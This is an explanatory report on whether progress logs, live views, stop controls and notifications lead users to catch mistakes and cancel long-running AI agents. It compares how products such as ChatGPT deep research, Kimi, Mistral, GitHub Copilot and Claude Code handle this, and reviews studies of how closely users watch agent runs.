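# Progress logs, live views and notifications: do they lead users to cancel long-running AI agents?

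## What a long agent run is, and what it takes to stop one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, like a search engine, web browser or command line, so that it can carry out tasks. Users give agents tasks that can take minutes or hours, such as researching a report, fixing a bug or planning a trip. Many products show a record of the work in progress, and some send a message to the user's phone or desktop when it ends. In principle, the record lets a user catch a mistake early and stop the agent before it wastes more time and money, but it is much less clear how often this happens in practice.

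Suppose a user asks a deep-research tool (an agent that reads many web pages and writes a report with citations) for an overview of the mobile money market in Congo. The user means the Republic of the Congo, but the agent takes the request to be about the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo next door. The agent's first three searches are for mobile money operators in Kinshasa, the larger country's capital, and all three appear on the user's screen within half a minute. The report will take another twenty minutes, and unless someone steps in, it will be decent but cover the wrong country.

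### The agent loop

An early mistake like this one can spread because the agent feeds the result of each step back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent program sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer with no tool request. In the Congo case, the model reads the results about Kinshasa before it picks its next search, so one wrong guess makes another more likely.

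How long a run lasts depends on how many times the loop repeats and how long each tool takes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents and found that the number and length of tool calls both vary enormously. A request took 10.8 tool calls on average, but half of all requests needed two or fewer, and one in a hundred needed 113 or more. A single call lasted anywhere from milliseconds to hours. Reading a file is nearly instant, for example, but running a large set of tests takes much longer. Only 4% of calls took longer than a minute, yet they made up 85% of total tool time.

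Most stretches of agent work are therefore short, and a few are very long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds for the coding agent Claude Code. Deep research is towards the long end, usually taking 10 to 25 minutes on the Chinese AI assistant Kimi, according to its help page *What to do if Deep Research gets stuck*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, so stopping them "early" has little meaning.

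A *run* is one stretch of agent work on a task, from the user's request until the agent finishes, fails or the user stops it. Studies of coding agents mostly count *turns* instead. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. For the Congo report, the run is one turn, unless the user halts the agent, corrects it and lets it carry on, which makes it two. Researchers use different names for a turn. Bolin calls it a turn, Zhu and colleagues call it a request, and Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, call it a session. Zhu and colleagues use "session" for a whole conversation, which contains 9.2 requests on average. Two figures "per session" can therefore differ about ninefold just because the studies define the word differently.

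The *trace* is the record of the agent's steps. Richards and colleagues gathered the traces that GitHub, the code-hosting site, publishes for its cloud agents on public projects. Each contains the user's prompt, the model's reasoning text, every tool call with its result, and a count of the text processed. The average trace has 45.6 tool calls, and GitHub's web page shows an abridged version. Even a small change to a program can produce a long trace. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) reprints one example that covers 16 minutes and 55 seconds of work in 45 rounds, the first of which only starts other software.

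Some products also show a *live view* of the screen or browser that the agent is operating, or just a list of steps or a status line. All of these are *progress displays* if the user can see them during the run. A trace opened afterwards may help the user find out what went wrong, but it comes too late for the user to stop the run.

### Five steps from display to cancellation

For a progress display to bring about a cancellation that makes sense, five things have to go right in a row:

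1. The error becomes visible. "Kinshasa" turns up in a search query on the screen.
2. The user looks, and does so while most of the run is still to come.
3. The user understands that the query means the wrong country.
4. The user judges that stopping is better than letting the agent carry on.
5. The stop control works.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, which is an invented and probably generous figure, users would cancel only about a third of the runs they should (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The overall success rate also can't exceed that of the weakest step. If users never look at half of their bad runs, improving the trace or the stop button can't lead them to cancel more than the other half.

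The Congo error is easy to spot because it shows up in plain words. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people checked the work of three agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's list of activities and what it had done. In one case the list showed the agent clicking on 4 July as a start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone reading only the list would have missed the error.

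Users can also look at a run without understanding it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. The participants mostly found traces illegible, though one recalled noticing that an agent was "looking at the wrong folder" and having to stop the run, so every step in the chain worked in that case. A user can look at a screen full of queries, miss the letters "DRC" in each of them, and come away reassured.

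The fourth step can be difficult because an agent that has gone wrong may recover. In three trials in Zhou and colleagues' study, people reviewing an agent's play in a cooking game saw that the result was off but missed the original mistake. The agent had kept acting after that, and they had expected it to correct itself. Stopping can also have a cost, since Kimi counts a run that the user stops by hand as a used credit. Kimi warns users not to end a run in the mistaken belief that it is stuck.

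The opposite risk is that a frozen display can lead someone to stop a run that is going fine, so counting cancellations is not enough. A *well-founded cancellation* is one that was better than letting the run continue, given what the user could see. The user who stops the agent after three searches about Kinshasa has a good reason, even if the agent would have noticed its mistake on the fourth, but a page that has not moved for a minute is probably not a good reason to stop.

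Early users of deep research in ChatGPT had a problem very similar to the Congo case. In the forum thread *Unable to Pause Deep Research When It Goes in the Wrong Direction*, one user had asked who would form a government after a 2025 election and could see the tool researching the 2021 election. This user could stop the run and start again, but not correct it. Another was ten minutes into research on the wrong person. Others in the thread could find no way to cancel at all, however closely they watched the run. These few complaints don't show how common the problem was.

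OpenAI has since changed the product. MacRumors (2026) quoted release notes from February 2026 announcing that users could change a run's direction partway through. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users review a research plan before the run begins and can interrupt at any time afterwards. If the plan names the country, a user can catch a mix-up between the two Congos before the first search.

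### Interrupting, steering, cancelling and pushing back

A user who has spotted the mistake can interrupt the agent without abandoning the report. *Interruption* means halting the agent in the middle of a turn, whatever happens next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress, and the agent waits for a new instruction. The user in the Congo case could likewise interrupt the agent, type "Brazzaville, not Kinshasa", and let it continue.

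*Steering* delivers the same message without stopping the agent. In the general-purpose and coding assistant that *KISS Sorcar* (2026) presents, the program adds the user's message to the conversation just before the next call to the model, which preserves the tool call in progress and the work already done. Steering is usually the least disruptive way to correct a misunderstanding that one sentence can fix.

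*Cancellation* ends the run for good before the agent has finished. The user then either drops the report or starts a new run with a clearer request. *Pushback* comes after the turn is over. Twenty minutes later the user opens the report, finds Kinshasa in the first paragraph, and writes back that this is the wrong country. The agent can redo the work, but the progress display hasn't saved any time.

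Only some interruptions turn into cancellations, and an interruption doesn't always mean the agent has made a mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a test of how well web-browsing agents handle interruptions, gives three reasons people interrupt long runs: to look at partial results, to correct an error they have spotted, and to revise their own goals. An interruption to look at partial results is a sign that someone is watching the run, not evidence that it was going badly.

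Published figures often combine interruptions with pushback, although interruptions are much less common. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. Their definition of pushback covers corrections, rejections and reports of failure, but not interruptions. The paper's abstract combines the two into a single figure of 50%, about eleven times the share of turns that users interrupted. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, instead counts interruption as a form of pushback.

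Sohail and colleagues use another measure. They define a "human intervention" as a comment that tags the agent and sets off a further run, and they found none in 58% of the code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent had proposed. That 58% therefore includes cases in which the developer watched the entire first run closely, as well as cases in which nobody looked at all.

### Runs that nobody watches

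An *unattended run* is one during which the user does not look at the progress display. People delegate work to have time for something else, so leaving a run unattended is not in itself a fault. Anthropic defines agentic work as something the AI does while the user watches, redirects it or steps away, and Kimi tells users that they can leave the page and will get a notification at the end. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study would rather do a task without an agent than have to check each of the agent's steps.

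Some rough arithmetic supports that participant. Suppose that one report in ten goes to the wrong country and that each takes twenty minutes. Watching all ten in full takes 200 minutes of the user's attention and saves, at best, just under twenty minutes of the agent's time. Watching only the first minute of each takes ten minutes and saves nearly as much if the error shows by then, but it misses later errors. Whether watching is worthwhile depends on how often agents fail, when the failure shows, and how much harm a wrong result does once the user has relied on it.

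Anthropic takes a similar view of oversight in general, saying that users do not need to approve every action but do need to be in a position to intervene when it matters. Zhou and colleagues object that the pause and takeover controls in current agents only help users who have noticed a reason to use them, and argue that without a prompt from the agent, users often miss the moment to intervene. In the Congo case, a user who goes for coffee after typing the request can intervene at any time but does not know there is a reason to.

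The question is whether visible progress leads users to cancel earlier and with better reason, or whether most long runs go unwatched. A low cancellation rate cannot answer this. Users may seldom cancel because their agents seldom go badly wrong. They may steer the agent instead, in which case the display has worked. Or they may not be looking, or may look and be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

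## What agent products show during a run, and how they can be stopped

To catch the Kinshasa mistake and act on it, a user needs a product that shows the search and offers a way to step in. In late 2026, most deep-research tools and cloud agents show at least some of their work as they run. Many let users redirect a run partway through, and nearly all keep going after the user closes the page. Their makers offer much less to users who want to end a run for good, and few explain what happens to half-finished work or whether a cancelled run counts against the user's allowance (the amount of agent work included in a subscription).

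### How ChatGPT's deep research changed

When OpenAI launched deep research in 2025, a sidebar summarized the agent's steps and sources. A run took 5 to 30 minutes, and OpenAI told users they could step away and wait for a notification. Users who stayed could see a mistake but not correct it. One forum user, for example, saw that their run was researching the wrong election.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), from 5 November 2025 users could click "update" in the sidebar to send the agent a message during a run. In OpenAI's example, a person researching bookshelves remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. The agent adjusts its approach, and the user loses no progress. OpenAI headed this note "Interrupt ChatGPT", but the feature is closer to steering the agent than stopping it.

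The February 2026 version of deep research still showed live progress and let users make changes mid-run, and it added an editable research plan. With the plan, users can do some of the checking right after typing the request, while they are still at the screen. The new version also let users restrict the research to websites they chose. In September 2026, OpenAI brought deep research to Codex and to ChatGPT Work, its general-purpose agent. Users can steer it there too.

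OpenAI's current help page lists the controls that users have during research, including changing the sources the agent can access. Cancelling is not listed, though the product may well have a stop button, and the page doesn't explain what happens to the material gathered so far if a user stops the run. The finished report comes with an activity history for users who were away.

### Kimi, Gemini and Mistral

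During the research, Kimi shows the search keywords, the agent's reasoning and the addresses of the pages it visits in real time. An average run involves 74 keywords and turns up 206 web addresses. Kimi's advice to users at this stage is to "wait patiently and avoid stopping the task manually".

Kimi's *Deep Research FAQ* tells users whose page looks abnormal to refresh it and not to click "Stop generating". Part of this advice is sound, because the run takes place on Kimi's servers and the agent may still be working when the page stops updating.

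Even when the research is clearly off track, Kimi advises the user to click a thumbs-down button "right away" and describe the problem, and does not recommend the stop button. Kimi then reviews the complaint within one to three business days and refunds the credits if it agrees. It does not suggest that the click ends or redirects the run, so a user who noticed "Kinshasa" in the first minute could follow this advice and still receive a report on the wrong country.

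Kimi describes such wrong turns as very rare and focuses on preventing them. Before the run, the agent asks clarifying questions, and Kimi encourages users to specify the time range and geographic scope. Their answers would clarify which Congo they mean, unless they click "Include everything" to skip the questions.

Gemini Deep Research also shows the user a plan before the run. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user can edit the plan, start the research and leave the chat. A report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, and Gemini then notifies the user. The page mentions no live display or stop button. According to AI Toolbox, a third-party site with guides to AI products, a side panel lists websites as Gemini visits them, with the name of each site, the page title or topic, and a status. AI Toolbox also reports that a typical run covers 30 to 60 sites and that the user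 cannot reject a source partway through. This is weaker evidence than Google's documentation, and the panel may have changed since the guide was written.

Software developers can also run Google's deep research from their own programs. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)*, they have to switch on "thinking summaries" to see progress. Otherwise the program may receive only the final result, after a run of up to 60 minutes. It is hard to tell a stuck run from a slow one without intermediate steps, and the person who started the thread thought that the jobs were hanging.

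The French company Mistral states that users can cancel a run, a point the others leave open. According to Mistral's *Can I cancel a running Deep Research?*, the user clicks "Cancel" next to the time estimate and confirms, and a message then marks the research as cancelled. The user can't resume it. The button is in the same box as the live updates, search summaries and reasoning, so a user who notices a problem there can cancel from the same place. Mistral does not explain whether any findings are kept or whether the run counts against the user's limit.

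### Cloud coding agents

A cloud coding agent, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, works on a copy of the user's project on a company's computers. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can follow the Copilot agent's session log (GitHub's name for the trace) during the run and see how long the run has lasted and how many tokens, or small chunks of text, it has processed. The run continues if users close their laptops, and they can check on it from a phone.

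If Copilot is heading in the wrong direction, the user can type a new instruction below the log. Copilot acts on it once the current tool call finishes. Since most tool calls take well under a minute, the correction should usually take effect quickly, although a long set of tests could delay it. GitHub introduced this kind of steering in November 2025 (*A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks*, 2025). Until then, users had to comment on the pull request, the page where a developer proposes a change to a project.

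A separate control, "Stop session", ends the run but keeps any commits (saved sets of changes) that the agent has already sent to GitHub. GitHub suggests using it when the task no longer needs doing or the user wants to start over with a new prompt. It recommends steering if the run is merely going the wrong way. If users follow this advice, a count of cancelled runs will miss many of the errors they catch and include some runs that had nothing wrong with them.

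Users can ask a chat assistant about a run instead of reading the log themselves. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) announced that the assistant can show the status of a run in progress and can fetch the log of a cloud agent's work to answer questions about what changed and why. Other people can also notice problems, because by default anyone with access to the project can see the runs of Copilot's cloud agent.

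Claude Code also runs in the cloud, where Anthropic invites users to watch and steer throughout or to leave and come back at the end. According to a troubleshooting entry in its quickstart guide, sessions are designed to keep running after the user closes the tab, and the agent finishes its current task and then waits. The entry presumably exists because some people expect closing the tab to end the work. A user who notices a mistake, closes the tab and starts again elsewhere may then have two runs going.

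The guide explains how to archive a session, which hides it from the list, and how to delete it permanently, but it does not describe a stop button. Deleting a session also removes its data, so it would be a bad choice for a user who wants to keep part of the work. A steering message sent during a run is easier to undo, because it waits in a queue until the agent reads it, and Anthropic lets the user take it back and edit it until then.

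Claude Code can also list the files the agent has changed, with the lines added and removed in each. The list can include edits the agent has not yet sent to GitHub. Programmers may be able to check this list faster than the trace, because they can spot an edit to the wrong file without reading why the agent made it.

A run on the user's own computer can have several helper agents working in the background. Anthropic lets users see these helpers and stop one of them from another device, such as a phone. Users can therefore cancel part of a job without necessarily losing the rest.

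OpenAI's Codex can also run in the cloud. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* states that coding tasks continue while the user's computer is asleep and that the user can pick them up again on a phone. According to the February 2026 release notes, the Codex app lets users "see agent progress and decisions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) adds that users of the desktop app can ask about their agents' progress by voice. This takes less effort than reading a trace, but users must rely on the assistant's account. None of these pages describes how to cancel a cloud run or what happens to partial results.

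OpenAI may also stop a run itself. With GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, it uses additional monitoring to detect when an agent may have misread its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it. A record of stopped runs could therefore include some that the user was happy with or had not looked at.

### Agents that operate a browser or a computer

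A search query is already text, so a research tool can simply print it. An agent that clicks its way through websites produces a series of screens, and its maker has to decide how to present them. Zhou and colleagues tried nine such systems and found three kinds of display:

- Clickable steps with screenshots: the agent's activity appears as a list, and clicking a step opens the matching picture of the screen. Manus, a general-purpose agent, works like this.
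- Activity embedded in a replayable screen view: the agent's actions or reasoning appear within the picture itself, and the user can move back and forth with a slider. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent of 2025, had this kind of display.
- Screenshot playback without a log: the user sees the pictures but no written account of the steps. Browser Use, a tool that lets a model control a web browser, is the example.

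A user checking quickly can skim a list of clickable steps for a wrong city or date, but has to open the screenshot to find out whether the agent really did the listed steps. With playback alone, the user has no list to skim and has to work out from the pictures what the agent was trying to do. In all nine systems, the agent almost never asked the user to confirm that the work so far was right. When an agent did pause, it was typically because it needed something like a password or payment details to continue.

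ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, had unusually clear stop controls. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) promised that the agent would narrate its work on screen and that users could interrupt it or take over the browser at any point. If a task seemed stuck, they could pause it, ask for a progress summary, or stop it and receive partial results. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted at MIT, adds that users could switch between a view of the agent's reasoning and actions and a view of its desktop.

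OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI's launch post from July 2026, describes an agent that can work on a project for hours. Users can follow its progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions. Neither the launch post nor the help page repeats the promise of partial results. A half-finished spreadsheet could well still be there after a user stops the agent, but users have to check for themselves.

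ChatGPT Work can use a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong website or works with the wrong information. Unlike Kimi's advice, this fits the Congo case very well. But users need to see the website to follow it, and OpenAI's page mentions only "any screenshots ChatGPT provides", not a live view. OpenAI contrasts the cloud browser with the one built into its desktop app, where users can follow and inspect the web page. The cloud browser, which OpenAI intends for handing off tasks, therefore seems harder to watch than the desktop one.

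The display can also be misleading. OpenAI lists two known faults: on an iPhone or iPad, a task may appear paused after the user approves an action, and the final screenshot is occasionally blank even though the task has finished. A user who trusts the screen might cancel a run that is working or repeat one that has already succeeded. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a quote request is slightly awkward because the business receives it twice.

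OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user leaves, pausing only when it needs information or confirmation. At first it could visit only public pages. In August 2026 OpenAI let subscribers on two of its paid plans use it on some websites that require signing in, and suggested that they hand off a task and step away. The agent still asks for confirmation before it completes a payment or reservation.

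Some runs now begin without the user there. A new email or Slack message can trigger a task in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI presents as a way to avoid repeatedly checking for updates. A plan that the user reviews just before the start is therefore not much of a safeguard for these runs.

### What a stopped run leaves behind, and what it costs

The table summarizes the makers' own accounts. A dash means that the help pages and announcements discussed above don't cover the feature, so the product may still have it.

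| Product | What the user sees during the run | Continues after the page closes? | Stop control | Partial results after stopping | Effect of stopping on the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research, OpenAI | Live progress | Yes, according to the 2025 launch post | Interrupting to change the focus; cancelling: — | — | — |
| Gemini Deep Research, Google | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Kimi Deep Research, Kimi | Keywords, reasoning, web addresses | Yes | "Stop generating", which Kimi advises against | — | Uses credits |
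| Deep research, Mistral | Updates, search summaries, reasoning | Yes | "Cancel", with no way to resume | — | — |
| Codex Cloud, OpenAI | Progress; level of detail: — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Copilot cloud agent, GitHub | Reasoning, tool use, tokens, duration | Yes | "Stop session" | Commits already on GitHub remain | — |
| Claude Code in the cloud, quickstart guide, Anthropic | The session as it runs, code changes | Yes | — | — | — |
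| ChatGPT Work with cloud browser, OpenAI | Progress, some screenshots | Yes | Advice to stop the task; how: — | — | — |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn), OpenAI | Narration, view of the screen | — | Pause or stop | Yes | Each new request counted |

The two right-hand columns are mostly dashes, but they cover what a user would want to know before stopping a run. If stopping would discard ten minutes of research, it may be worth waiting another ten for the agent to finish, whereas the user has much less to lose if the agent hands over whatever it has found.

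Whether stopping a run saves any of the user's allowance depends on what the company counts. The usage counter for deep research in ChatGPT shows how many tasks remain. When usage is counted by task, cancelling after one minute saves the user time but none of the allowance, unless the company gives the task back. ChatGPT agent had similar limits, with 40 requests a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro. Each new request counted toward the limit, though answers to the agent's clarifying questions did not. A Plus user who stopped a run and started again would therefore have used two of the 40.

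ChatGPT Work and Codex instead charge by the amount of work done, so cancelling early should in principle save what the rest of the run would have used, though OpenAI doesn't spell this out. Claude Code's cloud sessions count towards the same plan limits as other use of Claude. On GitHub, each message sent to steer a running agent uses credits, though probably fewer than letting the agent finish the wrong task.

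Kimi's rules are less clear about the charge for a stopped run. Kimi charges for the tokens a task actually consumes, which suggests that a short run should cost little. But it also says a manual stop uses credits because it has already reserved the computing resources, which suggests that a short run could still be expensive. One research task takes about 5 to 10% of a month's credits on Kimi's Moderato plan. If a stopped run costs as much as a full one, cancelling the Congo report after three searches and starting again would use 10 to 20% of the month's credits.

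Users get better terms when a run fails than when they stop it. Kimi does not charge for a task that fails and returns no valid result. Google has adopted a similar rule for Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google may have fixed the issue that was exhausting your Gemini usage*. The change came after Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, acknowledged that about one in ten requests can fail because of system errors. His announcement covers failures, not runs that the user stops. On Kimi, a user whose run really is stuck can therefore save credits by waiting for it to fail instead of stopping it, which is a slightly perverse incentive.

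Pressing stop may not end the run. In the forum thread *I Pressed Stop, Deep Research Pressed Continue*, a user of a preview version of Google's deep research waited 15 to 17 minutes, saw what looked like errors, pressed "Stop" and closed the chat. The next morning, the user found a charge of £187.74. A Google employee replied that the charge looked wrong and that the company was investigating. The thread ends without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the agent kept working overnight or the bill was a mistake.

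## How much users watch while an agent runs

A progress display only helps users who look at it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from waits of about a minute, during which users tend to split their time between the agent and something else. There is much less evidence about runs of ten minutes or more, and there appears to be no published figure for how often users look at a deep-research tool's progress display.

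### Staying, leaving and doing both

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily agent users who worked at a large technology company as engineers, designers and researchers. Their tools included coding agents, deep research, chat assistants, and image and video generators. The interviewers asked each participant to describe their two or three most recent waits instead of their usual habits, which probably made it harder to give a flattering general answer.

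Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. At least nine people must therefore both watch the agent and switch to other work, so those who watch and those who leave are mostly the same people.

Part of the problem was that participants couldn't tell how long a wait would last. One said an agent might take five seconds or an hour. Staying felt like wasted time, but people who left often got absorbed in something else and were gone longer than they meant to be. The same participant regularly missed the moment a run finished, even when watching for it.

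*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix among 18 people, most of them ordinary users of generative AI tools. When a task was complex or slow, 12 left the tool in the background and did something else. Some switched back to it from time to time. One checked the agent's to-do list and then switched away. That check would be enough in the Congo case if the list mentioned Kinshasa.

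### What the browser logs recorded

Interviews depend on memory, so Pu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 16 people and logged which browser tab they had open during each wait. Eight participants built small web tools, such as a page for assigning potluck dishes to guests, and eight made sets of short video clips. Everyone did two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one in the ordinary interface and one with Sidecar, a side chat the researchers designed for people waiting on an agent. The researchers encouraged participants to wait as they naturally would, including by doing other things, as long as they kept the agent's page open.

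With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, although the median wait was only 76 seconds. While waiting, they texted a partner, shopped for a gift, answered a manager's questions and looked at lunch menus. Ten of the 16 participants said they weren't quite happy with how they had used the time.

With Sidecar, participants left in only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs, so giving people something to do on the page can keep them there. But many said they paid attention to Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so some of the extra time on the page wasn't spent watching the agent. Participants also found the task more mentally demanding with Sidecar (a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, against 2.5 without it), and five said they engaged with it partly because it was new.

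What the agent displayed also seemed to affect how much participants watched. In the ordinary interface, they switched away substantially more when making videos than when building web tools. Those making videos mostly saw a spinner until the finished clip appeared, while those building web tools could watch the code and trace accumulate. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that a progress display gets people to watch.

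This is fairly weak evidence, though, because different people did the two kinds of task. The web group were software engineers and designers, while the video group were mostly designers and product managers. Their habits before the experiment also seem to have differed slightly. Six of the eight people in the web group said they watched an agent's progress while waiting, compared with four of the eight in the video group. The display may therefore explain only part of the difference.

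### What a tab log misses

A tab log records which page is in front, even if the user is looking at something else. One participant in Pu and colleagues' experiment picked up a phone but stayed on the agent's tab to keep the agent visible. The log would count this as time with the agent, along with any time the tab was open but nobody was reading it. The 35% covers only other browser tabs. The researchers put time in other applications, such as a code editor, in a separate category of "no recorded activity".

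A log of the active window can also undercount watching, because it records users as absent while they work in another window. Some of the people Chang and colleagues questioned kept the AI tool on a second monitor or in half of a split screen, where they could glance at it as they worked.

Eye tracking could fill some of these gaps. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. The paper points out that developer tools rarely have this information.

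But people can look straight at a mistake without noticing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wore eye-tracking glasses while they checked code that an agent had just written, some of which contained hidden defects. Gaze did not reliably distinguish the tasks in which participants fixed the defect from those in which they missed it. The share of time they spent not typing was a better sign, at 62% when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. It could therefore be hard to tell from a keystroke log whether someone is reading carefully or has left the room.

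People may also watch more closely when they know that someone is observing them. Pu and colleagues' participants thought aloud on a video call while sharing the agent's tab on the screen. On the other hand, the tasks were assigned and nobody needed the potluck page, so participants may have cared less about mistakes than they would at work. On balance, the 35% figure probably understates how much of a one-minute wait people spend on something else, but it is hard to say by how much.

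The stakes can greatly affect how much users watch an agent. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 30 participants did mental arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet on the same computer. The researchers had instructed the agent to introduce errors. Each correct entry earned 3 points, and each wrong one lost 12. The researchers chose this penalty after pilot studies, in which people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and were put off using the agent when it was larger.

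With this penalty, participants switched tasks about 12 or 13 times in each eight-minute session and spent about 9 to 13 seconds monitoring the agent per switch, or roughly two to three minutes per session. The researchers compared an ordinary chat window, a small always-visible window with text, and a version with colours, screenshots and spoken summaries. Participants did not look significantly more often or for longer with any of the three, but with the most elaborate one they left fewer errors in the spreadsheet, so a better display can make each look more useful.

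### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. These figures rely on the developers' own accounts of what they do.

A log is most useful to a developer who wasn't watching. If an agent deletes a file while its user is at lunch, the log may be the only way to find out when and why. But even if no developer did both, only 77% reported watching or keeping a log, so more than a fifth reported doing neither. Still, developers seem to want such records. When the researchers asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, about a third of the answers involved being able to see what the agent does and why.

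The researchers collected the responses in August and September 2026, through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They offered US$6 for a valid response and received 583 submissions, of which they kept about a third:

- They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplicate entries and failed attention checks. Five of these submissions identified themselves as bots or language models.
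- They removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes, for a survey they had designed to take 20 to 30.
- They removed seven more after reading them. One included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

This screening was strict and probably necessary, although it may have excluded some people who were simply quick. The main results pointed in the same direction for both recruitment channels. Still, the participants were volunteers who currently used agents, half of them daily, and 64% lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

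A bigger problem for this report is that "watching" can mean different things. A developer who reads every line of the trace and one who looks up every ten minutes could both truthfully say that they watch and intervene when needed. The survey was anonymous and asked about the past month, which should reduce exaggeration and faulty memory, but most developers probably know that they are supposed to keep an eye on their agents, so some may still overstate how much they do.

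The same developers' answers about approvals are a reason for some scepticism. Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command or open a file, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. It would be a little surprising if people paid closer attention to a scrolling trace that needs no response than to these requests. However, quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues also suggest that some developers may pay less attention to approvals because they are watching the agent's output instead, but nobody seems to have tested this.

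For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. When they did look at a trace, they skimmed it. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished.

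This may conflict less with the 57% than it seems to. The interviews took place a year before the survey, and a developer who skims the output now and then might well say in a survey that they watch it. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suggest that their participants had less need to watch because they split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly.

Some of these developers relied on run time and became suspicious when a run took abnormally long. Checking the run time takes much less attention than reading a trace, and it may catch an agent that is repeating the same steps. It would not catch the Congo mistake, because researching the wrong country takes about as long.

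Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports in its headline that agents at work remain mostly "monitored". In its April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is better evidence that people keep some control over their agents than that they watch them, since someone who approves every command without reading it, or ignores the run and reviews the code at the end, isn't running the agent on autopilot.

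### Why attention should fall as runs get longer

Psychologists and engineers faced a similar problem with machines long before AI agents. They call it *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than they should. A standard reference is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 paper *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. According to a summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), the paper treats complacency as a way of dividing attention in which people give less to whatever is automated. Wu and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks.

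Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and gives them less practice at it. A more reliable system makes this worse, because people see fewer failures to learn from.

All of this should apply to long agent runs. Users might as well watch the screen during a 76-second wait, but they usually have something better to do during a twenty-minute one. Most of a long run is also uneventful, and users who keep finding nothing wrong may reasonably stop looking.

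Running several agents at once divides attention further, since a person can read only one trace at a time. Four of the 16 participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment said they worked this way, and one described "skipping between conversations". But in April 2026, 69% of respondents to the Stack Overflow survey said they used a single agent in their current workflows.

Researchers have only partly studied how much users watch AI agents while they run. The best evidence is on how an agent's success affects watching. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed examined the AI's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

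Their experiment gives some support to the idea that people become less vigilant after a run of good results. Each participant worked through six programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed a test, and in some it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent got one task right in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11, so a single success may have been enough to make them less vigilant again.

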